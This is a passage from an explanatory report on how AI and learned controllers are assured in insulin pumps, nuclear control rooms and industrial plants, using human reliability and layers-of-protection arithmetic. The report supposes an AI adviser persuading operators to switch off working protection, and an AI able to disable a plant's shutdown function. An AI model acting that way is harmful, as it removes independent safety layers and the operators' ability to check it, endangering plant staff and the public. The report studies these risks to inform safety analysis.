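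Together with the hotel trial, these results suggest that the network probably controls average glucose better than patients do. But the large trials tested algorithms other than UMPC, and a hybrid system's results depend partly on a person who still announces meals, much as Tesla's crash figures depend partly on a supervising driver. The results also don't show that the network makes fewer rare, severe errors, because a copy could differ from the original in those cases without noticeably changing the average.

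Specialists set a higher human standard than patients. Ying and colleagues compared doses recommended by software with doses chosen by senior endocrinologists in a trial of 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the doctors, close enough for the software to count as no worse. The software advised doctors, who accepted 98.9% of its recommendations, rather than controlling insulin in a closed loop. Patients accepted a smaller share of recommendations in a trial of a learning calculator called ABC4D. They accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control was no better with ABC4D.

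### Without mealtime doses

Newer trials have returned to full automation. In FCL@Home, published in December 2025, people aged 14 to 60 used a fully automatic system, with no manual mealtime doses, for five supervised days and then for a week at home. According to Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?*, their time in range was about 6 percentage points higher than with their usual care, and about 13 points higher among those who had started with the poorest control. Most of the gain came at night, when people are least able to dose themselves. Exercise was harder to manage. In 82 supervised sessions, glucose fell below 70 mg/dL 16 times and the person had to stop and take sugar, though it never fell below 54.

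The system, AIDANET, also comes from Virginia, and its next version runs on a neural network that takes up only 11 kilobytes. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a test of this version by Pryor and colleagues on six adults at home. Over a week, the participants' glucose was in range 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% on their usual commercial systems. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.9%, a difference of about ten minutes a day. Six people are too few to tell whether either difference is real.

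Pryor's team also measured how far individual doses differed from the original algorithm's, which an average can't show. The difference was under 0.032 units for 99% of commands and zero when glucose was below 70. At one command every five minutes, the remaining 1% comes to about three commands a day, so the size of those differences matters. A larger trial, with 40 adults, was due to finish in July 2026, according to Tundra Space.

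Kovatchev next aims to build a network that adapts to its user, which would be much harder to check. As long as the network only imitates UMPC, engineers can look up the intended dose for any situation, just as the ACAS Xu table gives the intended turn. If a network learns to do better than UMPC, its doses will sometimes differ from UMPC's by design, and someone will have to determine whether a difference is an improvement or a fault.

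*Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, a paper from October 2026, argues that even a network that predicts glucose accurately may not be safe for dosing insulin. People take insulin when they eat, so in their records glucose often rises soon after a dose. A network could forecast those records well and still have learned that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on this network could withhold insulin when glucose is high.

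### Rules for imperfect parts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, sets numerical limits for glucose sensors. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires makers to compare readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. In adults, they must show with 95% confidence that more than these shares of readings are close enough:

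| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not grossly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% within 15 mg/dL | 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70–180 mg/dL | 70% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% within 15% | 99% within 40% |

The rule also requires that no reading in the clinical study be below 70 when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising when it is actually falling fast.

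With one reading every five minutes, these limits allow nearly three readings a day, or 1%, to be off by more than 40%. Someone dosing by hand could act on one of them and inject a full wrong dose. A closed loop can correct in small steps and gets another reading five minutes later, so scattered errors tend to average out.

Persistent errors are worse, though perhaps not as bad as they sound. If a sensor reads 40% high all night and the controller holds the reading at 110 mg/dL, true glucose is 110 ÷ 1.4, or about 79 mg/dL, which is still in range. The error becomes dangerous when something else, such as exercise the evening before, also lowers glucose. A true value of 54 would then show as 76, and the controller might keep delivering insulin.

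There is no numerical limit for the controller itself. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), which began with the agency's decision on Control-IQ, requires clinical data that the agency considers adequate. Unless the FDA makes an exception, the controller may work only with sensors and pumps that have met their own rules. It must stay safe when a connection drops or data arrive outside the expected bounds, and it must log its commands, alarms and faults so that investigators can tell which part failed.

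Whether or not the algorithm is a neural network, developers must trace every hazard to a control that they have validated. A network can meet this requirement more easily than it can meet aviation's software standard, DO-178C, because developers can address the risk of overdose with a cap on insulin delivery. A learned controller may therefore be easier to get approved in medicine than in aviation, provided that safety depends mainly on the limits around it.

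The FDA does not expect the controller to be free of errors. When it authorised Control-IQ, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could still occur, as Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports. Makers therefore need a fallback. The Omnipod 5, a commercial system, changes mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and then gives no more than the preset basal insulin, according to a device summary published by Innolitics. Pumps worked roughly this way before automation. The basal dose can still be too much for someone who has just been running, and the fallback does not protect against a sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong numbers.

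### When stopping causes the harm

In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pumps could falsely detect a blockage, sound an alarm and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The injury rate can't be calculated and compared with that of hand dosing without knowing how many people used the pumps and for how long.

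The fault was in the pump's check for blockages, not in its dose calculation. A real blockage is dangerous because the user gets no insulin while the pump's records may show that it delivered some, so it makes sense for the pump to stop and sound an alarm. But when the alarm is false, stopping the pump causes the insulin shortage that the alarm is meant to prevent. A user who is awake can restart the pump quickly, but a sleeping user may go without insulin for hours. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real blockages.

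An insulin pump, unlike the tank's inlet, can stay shut off for only a few hours. Reverting to preset basal doesn't help, because that insulin comes through the same pump. The remaining backup is an injection by syringe or pen, which requires someone to be awake to give it.

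## An AI adviser in the nuclear control room

Shutting down a nuclear reactor does not make it safe, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends and the plant has to go on cooling it. Automatic systems do much of this work, but operators have to carry out some steps, and a safety analysis has to estimate how often they will get those steps wrong. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) traces the wider practice, called probabilistic risk assessment, to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the likelihood and consequences of severe reactor accidents. The part that deals with people is called human reliability analysis, and no other industry has quantified human error in such detail. The same calculations show what an analyst would need to know before crediting an AI adviser with any safety benefit.

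### From a task to a probability

The most widely used method has been THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set it out in draft for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. Their numbers came from control rooms, bomb-building and chemical plants, and partly from expert judgement. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, teach it roughly as follows:

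1. Break the task into subtasks and draw them as a tree, with a success branch and a failure branch at each.
2. Find the closest match for each subtask in the handbook's tables and read off its error probability.
3. Multiply that by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience.
4. Raise the result if an earlier error makes this one more likely.
5. Add up every path that ends in failure. A path on which somebody notices the error and corrects it counts as a success.
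6. Change the doubtful numbers and see how far the total moves.

In one of the course's examples, operators have to isolate the reactor's coolant system from a separate cooling circuit. They must restore signal power, restore control power and close at least one of two valves. Each power step goes wrong once in 100 times, as does closing the first valve, but the second valve has a failure probability of 0.5. That looks odd until one considers who is closing it, namely an operator who has already failed to close the first. The total is

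0.01 + 0.01 + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.025

or one failure in 40 attempts. Had the analyst treated the valves as independent, the two together would have contributed 0.0001 instead of 0.005.

Kelly and Boring put ordinary performance at between one error in 100 opportunities and one in 1,000. Exceptionally good performance may reach one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and poor performance is one in ten or worse. They note that regulators are tempted to push these figures lower, which they call unrealistic. The figures are uncertain. A typical entry has a median of 0.001 and an "error factor" of 5, so the true value probably lies between 0.0002 and 0.005, a 25-fold range.

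Working conditions can affect the chance of error more than the task itself does. SPAR-H, a simplified method derived from THERP, gives a simple action a base error rate of one in 1,000. In the course's example of restoring a plant's service water, the crew has barely enough time (×10), is under high stress (×2) and faces a complex job (×5), so the estimate rises to one in ten.

### What a second person adds

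Step 4 matters most for a checker. If an operator and a checker each err once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, both err together once in 10,000 times. THERP replaces the assumption of independence with five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person errs after the first person has erred. In the formulas, k is the second person's error rate when working independently.

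| Dependence | Checker's error rate after an operator error | With k = 1% | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,680 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The analyst bases the level of dependence on how closely the two tasks are related, how near they are in space and how soon one follows the other. At high dependence, the checker removes only about half of the operator's errors.

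Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write the five formulas as one:

P(second errs | first has erred) = a + (1 − a)·k

where the weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When both people have the same error rate, a is exactly the correlation r from the discussion of second checkers. The two radiologists in the Danish screening programme, with a correlation of about 0.56, would count as slightly more than highly dependent.

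The formula limits how much a better checker can improve safety. Even a checker with k = 0 errs a seventh of the time after an operator error at moderate dependence, and half the time at high dependence. Cutting k from one error in 100 to one in 10,000 reduces joint errors at moderate dependence by only about 6%. Giving the checker different information or a different place to work could help far more.

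Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. To estimate the weight, a, from evidence, they used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, and counted how often a student who got one step wrong also got a later one wrong. For the eight pairs of steps they list, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%.

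Those numbers are too unreliable to use yet. In one of the pairs scored at 100%, only one of the 16 students failed both steps. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, so they cannot be used to estimate how often dependence is absent. The calculation also assumes that a student unaffected by earlier errors would fail a step only once in 1,000 times, but students failed one of the steps in a third of the trials. If that were the step's error rate without the influence of earlier errors, the weight for one pair would fall from 53% to 30%. The correct weight is presumably between the two, since earlier errors may have caused some of those failures. Professional operators would have been better subjects, but they made hardly any errors on such a simple simulator.

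The NRC has published a newer model that examines both what two actions have in common and how the first failure changes the situation in which people perform the later ones. This model fits an AI adviser more naturally, because the adviser's wrong answer changes what the operator believes about the plant.

### Errors that somebody puts right

People also catch their own mistakes. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that comparisons between AI and people often leave this out because they score a single attempt at a single question. If a person fails at a task 5% of the time and fails to recover from 5% of those errors, the final failure rate is 0.25%. An AI that matches the person's 5% on a benchmark but never notices its errors would have a final failure rate twenty times higher.

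The 0.25% figure again assumes independence. With THERP's moderate dependence it would be about 0.9%, and with high dependence about 2.6%. Dependence seems likely in the paper's setting, where robots sort radioactive waste inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that people traditionally reach into through thick gloves. The windows are small and often cloudy, so the poor view that makes a robot grasp a sharp object badly may also keep the operator from noticing. Some errors also allow no recovery, such as when the object has pierced the robot's protective sleeve and putting it down properly no longer helps.

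A fair human benchmark for a control room would therefore count only the errors that nobody corrects in time.

### An AI in the checker's place

An AI adviser that replaced the human checker would watch the same plant data and comment on what the operator is about to do. The analysis needs the same kinds of input as before, but most are missing.

| Input | For a human checker | For an AI adviser |
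|---|---|---|
| Error rate on this task | THERP's tables, with wide margins | Measurable in a simulator, for one fixed version of the model |
| Effect of conditions | Multipliers for stress, time and so on | No established multipliers for failed sensors or unfamiliar plant states |
| Error rate once the operator has erred | Five formulas with poorly supported weights | No data |
| Chance that the operator heeds a correct warning | Tables of recovery factors | No nuclear data for language models |
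| Chance that the operator follows wrong advice | The same five formulas | No nuclear data for language models |

*Human Reliability Analysis*, a page on an online wiki, calls all error rates for operators working with AI advisers illustrative, because nobody has measured them. It proposes adding three kinds of failure to the standard methods: following wrong advice, overriding correct advice, and failing to notice that the AI has made something up. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear laboratory. They found that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of a nuclear plant affect people's trust in language models. Experiments in other fields gave mixed results, with higher risk making people rely on automation more in some and less in others.

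The arithmetic can still show which missing numbers matter. Suppose an AI is right 94% of the time, so k is 6%, and an operator errs once in 100 times. If the AI only checks the operator, who acts on every correct warning, both err about once in 1,670 times when their errors are independent and once in 189 times when dependence is high. Raising the AI's accuracy to 99% would change the high-dependence figure only to once in 198, so accuracy hardly matters when dependence is high.

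If the AI gives its answer first, its accuracy matters much more. The overall error rate is then

P(error) = q·f + (1 − q)·e

where q is how often the AI is wrong, f is how often the operator goes along with a wrong answer, and e is how often the operator errs despite a correct one. With q = 6%, and even if e is zero, the pair does better than the unaided operator only if f is below one in six. Operators would have to reject more than five out of every six wrong answers. Even the most experienced radiologists in the experiment with made-up AI suggestions did not manage that.

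The result is different for the crew restoring service water, who err one time in ten without help. If the adviser remained 94% accurate in an emergency, they could follow it blindly and still make fewer errors than before. This is the best case for an AI adviser, because it helps most when people are most error-prone. But emergencies are rare, so the model's training data will include few real ones, and the model may also be least accurate then.

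### Bye's objection

Bye contrasts the 94% that satisfies AI engineers with the 10⁻⁶ that nuclear process control needs, whatever the technology. His objection applies most strongly to language models. He thinks a conventional machine-learning model can to some extent be validated like other deterministic software, but language models can invent things, so in his view nobody can in principle trust them completely.

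The objection is a sound warning against using benchmark scores in a safety analysis, but the comparison is less direct than it looks. Human operators don't achieve 10⁻⁶ either. On Kelly and Boring's figures, ordinary operators' error rates are 1,000 to 10,000 times higher, if both figures are per opportunity. Plants reach such low rates by combining layers of protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic protection fails once in 10,000 demands and that operators then fail to step in once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the plant fails once in a million demands. Replacing the operators with a 94% accurate AI would raise that to six in a million. That is six times the target, whereas the AI's 6% error rate alone is 60,000 times the target.

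The weak point is the assumption that the AI and the automatic protection fail independently. An AI that reads the same faulty sensor as the protection may report normal conditions just when the protection fails to act. It could also persuade operators to turn off protection that is working. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators with no AI cut back the emergency cooling because they had misread the state of the reactor.

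Bye asks whether plants can use AI safely "even if the AI itself is not safe", a question he attributes to Winther. A plant can sometimes do this with an AI controller if it has a separate shutdown system, because that system works independently of the AI's recommendations. An AI adviser is harder to isolate because its purpose is to influence the operator. Even if the plant gives the AI no safety credit, the analyst must therefore determine whether the operators still deserve the credit they had before the AI was introduced.

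Bye doubts that AI will bring new kinds of human failure beyond those of ordinary automation. He argues that the person's role towards the technology is what matters, and that methods that start from the person can still handle it. He may well be right about the structure of the analysis, since an operator who follows a wrong AI could share a branch of the tree with one who follows a wrong alarm computer. But that branch needs an error rate, and the rate for an alarm computer may not fit a system that produces fluent arguments for its advice.

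He is also sceptical of oversight by people who don't understand what they are overseeing. He doesn't expect anyone to explain the inner workings of a model, but thinks an adviser might be able to give the reasons for its conclusions. For example, it could name the two or three readings that point to a leak. The operator could then confirm those readings on a separate instrument, and would have much more to check than with a diagnosis alone.

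To keep operators alert, Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, an adviser that randomly mixes good and bad advice. In a running plant, this would deliberately add errors, and an operator who had just rejected several of them might reject a real warning. In a simulator, it would be a useful experiment because it would directly measure f, the fraction of wrong answers that operators follow. If operators rejected 17 wrong answers in a row, spread across different crews, we could be 95% confident that they follow fewer than one in six.

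### What a simulator study measured

*NuHF-Claw* is one of the more elaborate attempts to build such an adviser. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, designed it for digital control rooms, where operators work through layers of screens instead of a wall of dials. Such rooms have brought new errors, such as losing one's place among the screens or mistaking the mode a system is in. The adviser works in several stages:

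1. A neural network reads 33 plant measurements and identifies what has gone wrong.
2. A second component finds the relevant written procedure and maps each step to the buttons and screens it requires.
3. A simulated operator, built on a psychological model of memory, vision and movement, carries out those steps to predict how long a person will need.
4. A language model estimates how likely a person is to make an error under the current conditions.
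5. A "safety gate" combines the last two results into a single risk figure. If the risk is low, the system may help with minor navigation between screens. If the risk is high, it may only make suggestions, and the operator must approve any action.

The researchers tried it on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using shutdown procedures. The paper describes three graduate students in nuclear science, each working for 20 to 40 minutes, but later refers to six participants, which fits better with the roughly three hours of data. The students had an incentive to work fast. They marked each step on a card before and after doing it, which eliminated skipped steps.

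According to the paper, the predicted times closely matched the students' recorded cursor movements, and the predicted workload agreed with questionnaires they filled in afterwards. The system rated one of three operator roles as far busier than the other two, with a score of 56 against 33 and 37. The researchers identified one screen sequence, which took 11 interactions in a row, as a likely source of confusion.

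These results are useful for designing screens, but they don't show that the adviser prevents errors. The study didn't compare error rates with and without the adviser, or report how often the advice was wrong or what the students did when it was. It also didn't test professional crews.

The gate has a weakness that better data would not fix. It requires human approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to err, which is when that approval is least useful. Letting the AI act alone then could be worse. The gate could instead require approval from a second operator who is less busy, and the workload scores suggest that there often is one. The language model can also be too slow, because it needs up to 150 seconds to estimate the risk in a complex situation and some reactor events are over sooner than that.

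Measuring the benefit properly would take a lot of simulator time. If an adviser halved operator errors from 1% to 0.5%, a trial would need about 4,700 attempts with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harder scenarios would require fewer attempts because people err more often in them. A trial could also plant wrong advice, as in the mammography experiments, and use a few dozen cases to measure how often operators follow it, which is the most important number. Yamani and colleagues were running experiments in 2025 on whether colour-coding a language model's confidence changes how people use it, and were extending them to compare students with laboratory employees.

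### Plans for reactors with fewer people

Governments are already planning for AI that does much more than advise. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI architecture for ADANES, its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) lists its five layers: shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of the physical system, coordination between AI agents, and "continuous evolution". Together they would cover a plant's life from design to maintenance. Wang Shoujun, president of the Chinese Nuclear Society, considers the spread of language models into the industry inevitable, and ADANES's developers argue that planning for it is better than trying to prevent it. Zaremba replies that opaque models conflict with the transparency that nuclear safety requires.

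The reactor's physics may offer some protection. In an accelerator-driven design, the core cannot keep a chain reaction going without neutrons from a particle accelerator, so a simple non-AI switch can stop the reaction by cutting the beam. The fuel would still need cooling. The fifth layer is more troubling if it means that models keep learning while in use, because each change would weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

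At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium on 3 December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, described AI that would interpret plant data, detect small deviations early and recommend action. According to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, one of his slides included an estimate of less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". *AI Helping Build Better Nuclear Reactors* describes a related government project with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The project aims to cut operating costs by more than half while keeping human oversight.

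Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that the slide showed a concerted effort to remove people from the loop, and called this unheard of in other safety-critical fields. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who was in the audience, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into serious accidents and that people would lose the knowledge they need to step in.

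404 Media's account doesn't make clear what the 5% measures, so it is hard to tell how radical a change it would be. Automatic controllers already hold levels and pressures steady, so operators may perform only a tiny share of all control actions in a quiet week. If the figure refers to decisions, or to hours with somebody in the room, the change would be much larger. Either way, it covers normal operation, when the operators matter least. Guerra's second worry is the stronger one, because the plant would still depend on people in an emergency while giving them little practice. Regular simulator sessions could make up for some of the lost practice, but their cost would reduce the savings.

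Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, think the decisive test for such plants is whether control can pass between machine and human at an acceptable risk. The transfer can fail, they write, if the machine asks for help too late, if the operator takes over without knowing the state of the plant, or if the operator hands control back when the machine is not fit to have it. Their example, from the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, involved ordinary automation. An incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod let the reactor's power climb too high within about 40 seconds, so an adviser that took 150 seconds to assess the risk would have been too slow to help.

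Bye does not rule out a fully autonomous reactor, but would judge it by its worst-case accident. He can imagine accepting one on the Moon or deep underground at a remote site. For normal industrial plants, he expects the requirement for human oversight to stay. The worst-case accident seems a better basis for the argument than a percentage of human intervention, since an AI error that would be unacceptable in a large plant near a city could be acceptable in a small reactor that cools itself without power or people.

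Experiments have begun on a small scale. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University were the first in the United States to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time.

### What the regulators require

Most American nuclear plants have so far used AI to search documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered the chance to integrate AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted. In August, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant developed with industry groups. The company's earlier product, used at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, finds passages in millions of pages of regulations and reports.

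An AI tool that searches documents is outside the control loop as long as engineers use it at their desks. Bye warns that the same tool enters the loop once it gives live advice to the control room. This can happen without any change to the software, for example when an operator asks the tool for the right procedure during an alarm.

The NRC has no separate licence for AI. In Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?*, an NRC spokesperson said that a plant wanting to use AI in a safety-related application must either get the agency's approval or document why the AI would have no more than a minimal effect on the events in its safety analysis. At the time of the interview, nobody had asked to use AI in an NRC-regulated activity. The agency was also studying where rules written before modern AI might have gaps. *Me, Myself, and AI*, a session at the NRC's March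 2026 conference, started from the premise that AI is redefining operational boundaries. Bye, who spoke there, later argued that engineers should first define the boundaries and then decide what each one requires of the technology.

The second route, the finding of minimal effect, suits a document search tool but is harder to justify for anything that tells operators what to do. The safety analysis already includes human error probabilities, so the plant would have to show that the adviser doesn't raise them appreciably, and the data to show this don't exist.

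As Mascherona and colleagues explain, British law instead requires a plant to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it added. The plant must normally also show through a probabilistic analysis that the remaining risk meets numerical targets. Under the first requirement, if good evidence showed that an AI adviser prevented errors at modest cost, a plant might have to explain why it didn't have one.

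The numerical part lacks the same data, a problem Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has already met with ordinary computer screens. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a study ONR commissioned, found that companies usually base their claims about operators on methods that are older than computer interfaces and can estimate errors at a screen poorly. Newer methods that deal with errors of thinking were not yet fully developed. The study therefore put more weight on how a company designed the interface, and on evidence that it had looked for likely errors and reduced them. For an AI adviser, the company would have to show an inspector which wrong answers the developers had anticipated, and how an operator with a minute to check the advice could tell that it was wrong.

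The Department of Energy (2026) is also promoting AI at an earlier stage, reactor licensing. With Microsoft, the company Everstar and two national laboratories, it demonstrated tools that speed up licence applications. Guerra and Khlaaf object that engineers come to understand why a plant is safe by working out the argument themselves, so a generated document could be free of errors and still leave them without that understanding. They also warn that a tiny mistake in a licensing document can have cascading effects. Reviewers have more time to find such a mistake than operators in a control room would, but if they miss it, operators may years later face a plant that behaves differently from its procedures, and an adviser trained on those procedures would be wrong in the same way.

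## Language models in industrial plants and power grids

Refineries, waterworks and power grids run on operational technology, the computers and instruments that read sensors and move valves, pumps and switches. They already use trained models, mostly to predict breakdowns and flag odd readings, and some new equipment has AI built in. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States and Australia, published joint advice for owners who want to add more. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), whose first listed author is the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers machine learning in general, language models, and agents that act on their own.

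### What the agencies advise

According to the guidance, predictive models are typically used close to the process, from the local controllers up to the software that supervises a whole site, while language models are typically used in the business offices, on data copied out of the plant. The agencies prefer that the plant send this data out, so that the AI has no standing connection back in.

The document's strongest statement about language models is in a table of risks, under "reliability". It warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI can make up plausible but false data. This isn't quite a ban, since "almost certainly" leaves room for an exception, although the document doesn't describe one. "Such as" extends the warning to other AI without specifying how far. The warning can't cover every trained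 model, because the same document lists small predictive models that help a local controller keep equipment in a known safe state, without advising against them.

In their voluntary guidance, the agencies define safety as physical safety but don't define a safety decision. Closing a fuel valve to prevent an explosion is clearly one. Telling an operator that an alarm is probably false should count too, since the operator may act on it, but a plant's owner could argue that the operator made the decision.

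It says that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and that owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It warns that when an AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Operators should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses, and keep their manual skills.

The advice on fallback is more concrete. Any process that uses AI needs a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The owner should set the performance and safety thresholds for reverting, and the plant's safety procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

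The guidance's worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs but sets no number for false alarms, specifying only that they should be "rare". The guidance also doesn't quantify how much safety a person in the loop adds, though process engineers have a standard way to estimate this.

### The layers around a furnace

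A fired heater is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops while the burners stay on, a tube can overheat and burst, and in some refinery units the contents could kill people. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis, uses this case to explain IEC 61511, the process-industry standard that also governs the tank's cutoff. The plant has layers of protection. The ordinary control system keeps the liquid flowing, an alarm calls the operator if it stops, and a separate shutdown function cuts off the fuel.

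Layers-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, multiplies the rate at which trouble starts by the chance that each layer fails to stop it:

accidents per year = control failures per year × P(operator fails) × P(shutdown fails)

Suppose the flow control fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the shutdown function fails once in 100 demands. Then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one accident in 10,000 years. No single layer comes anywhere near that figure. The control system isn't especially reliable and the operator is much worse than the shutdown function, but together they are enough.

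The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so much of the method is rules about what counts as a layer. According to the Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010), a layer must be independent of the original failure and of the other layers. It must also be big, fast and strong enough for the job, and the plant must maintain it and validate its claimed failure probability. Course slides from Purdue University add that an analyst may not count training or preventive maintenance as a layer, or count the operator twice.

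The control system can also act as a protection layer. When the flow drops, many heaters automatically turn their burners down to a small flame, which protects the tubes and spares the plant a slow restart. IEC 61511 caps the credit for this layer at a tenfold reduction in risk. Marszal explains that the plant shouldn't claim any credit if the same control loop caused the low flow, since a flow meter that has already failed can't protect the tube. The standard also allows at most two parts of one accident scenario to run through the control system. In the heater, the original failure and the operator's alarm are already two.

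An operator who responds to an alarm commonly gets the same tenfold credit. The Purdue slides require a proper alarm in a place that is always staffed, procedures and training for the response, and about 20 minutes to act. Analysts may use a human error probability, of the kind calculated in nuclear analyses, to check that the credit is justified. According to the Process Improvement Institute, some companies give operators no credit, partly because human error is hard to measure on site.

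The tenfold credit has to account for hardware failures as well as operator errors. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the sensor, computer, display and valve together fail 4.5% of the time with ordinary control equipment, or 2.4% with safety-rated equipment. With ordinary equipment, an operator who misses one alarm in ten would bring the total failure rate to about 14%. The credit allows at most 10%, so the operator can miss only about 6% of alarms. Even an operator who never missed one would raise the credit to just a factor of about 22, because the equipment would still fail. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for checking whether a person has enough time to decide and act, and also limits the credit to tenfold.

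### Replacing the controller with an AI

The table shows the accident rate if an AI controls the flow and fails once a year, instead of once every ten years like the old controller. The AI may be more efficient the rest of the time.

| Arrangement | Control failures | Operator fails | Shutdown fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 years |
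| AI controller | 1 a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Same AI also advises the operator | 1 a year | No credit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 years |
| Same AI can also switch off the shutdown function | 1 a year | No credit | No credit | 1 a year |

The result in the second row is bad, but a plant can plan for it. The owner could restore the original rate with a shutdown function that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

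In the third row, the AI's error rate hasn't changed, but the operator now asks the same AI whether the alarm is real. Because the AI has misread the liquid as flowing, it will probably answer that the sensor is faulty. The operator no longer provides an independent check, so the analyst removes the credit for the operator's response. This rule is deliberately harsh. If operators still acted on half of these alarms, the accident rate would be one in 200 years, but nobody could claim that figure without measuring it. For the shutdown function alone to make up the whole difference, it could fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, which is at the edge of the strictest of the four safety levels.

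Separating the two jobs would be much cheaper. The plant could use a different system with its own flow meter as the adviser, or bar the AI from commenting on alarms about equipment it controls. The agencies' phrase "human in the loop" applies to both the second and third rows, although their accident rates differ by a factor of ten.

Alternatively, the owner could keep the old controller as a fallback, with a monitor that switches to it before the flow gets too low, as in runtime assurance. If this caught nine AI failures in ten, loss of flow would again occur once in ten years. The fallback would need a meter that the AI's failure doesn't affect, and the plant would have to run something outside the main control system to stay within the limit of two. Marszal warns that a standby copy of the control computer doesn't count as redundancy for this purpose.

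### Trials in real plants and simulated ones

A failure rate lower than the assumed once a year is hard to justify, even for a good AI controller. In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller operate the valves of a distillation column for 35 days. Experienced staff had been setting the valves by hand because conventional controllers had not managed the job. The plant adopted the AI permanently in 2023, after about a year of further operation.

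By the arithmetic used for road deaths, 35 days without a serious failure show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than once every 12 days or so. A year without one shows that there are fewer than three a year. To claim a rate of one failure in ten years, an owner would need about 30 years without a failure, or one year without a failure across 30 similar columns. The trial shows that learned control of a real plant is possible and useful. The owner can get that benefit without claiming any reliability for the AI, provided the other layers of protection are enough to keep the plant safe on their own.

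Google has used a similar arrangement to cool its data centres, where a mistake would mostly threaten computers. In the version it described in 2018, a learned controller proposed new settings every five minutes. Software checked them against limits the operators had set, the local control system checked them again, and the operators could return to conventional control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

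Language models have been used less on live equipment. In *LLM4PLC* (2024), Fakih and colleagues used them to write programs for programmable logic controllers, the small, rugged computers that run industrial machines. When a syntax checker, a compiler and a verification tool returned errors to the model for correction, the success rate rose from 47% to 72%. Engineers can test a program before loading it, so a fault delays the work but endangers safety only if it gets past testing.

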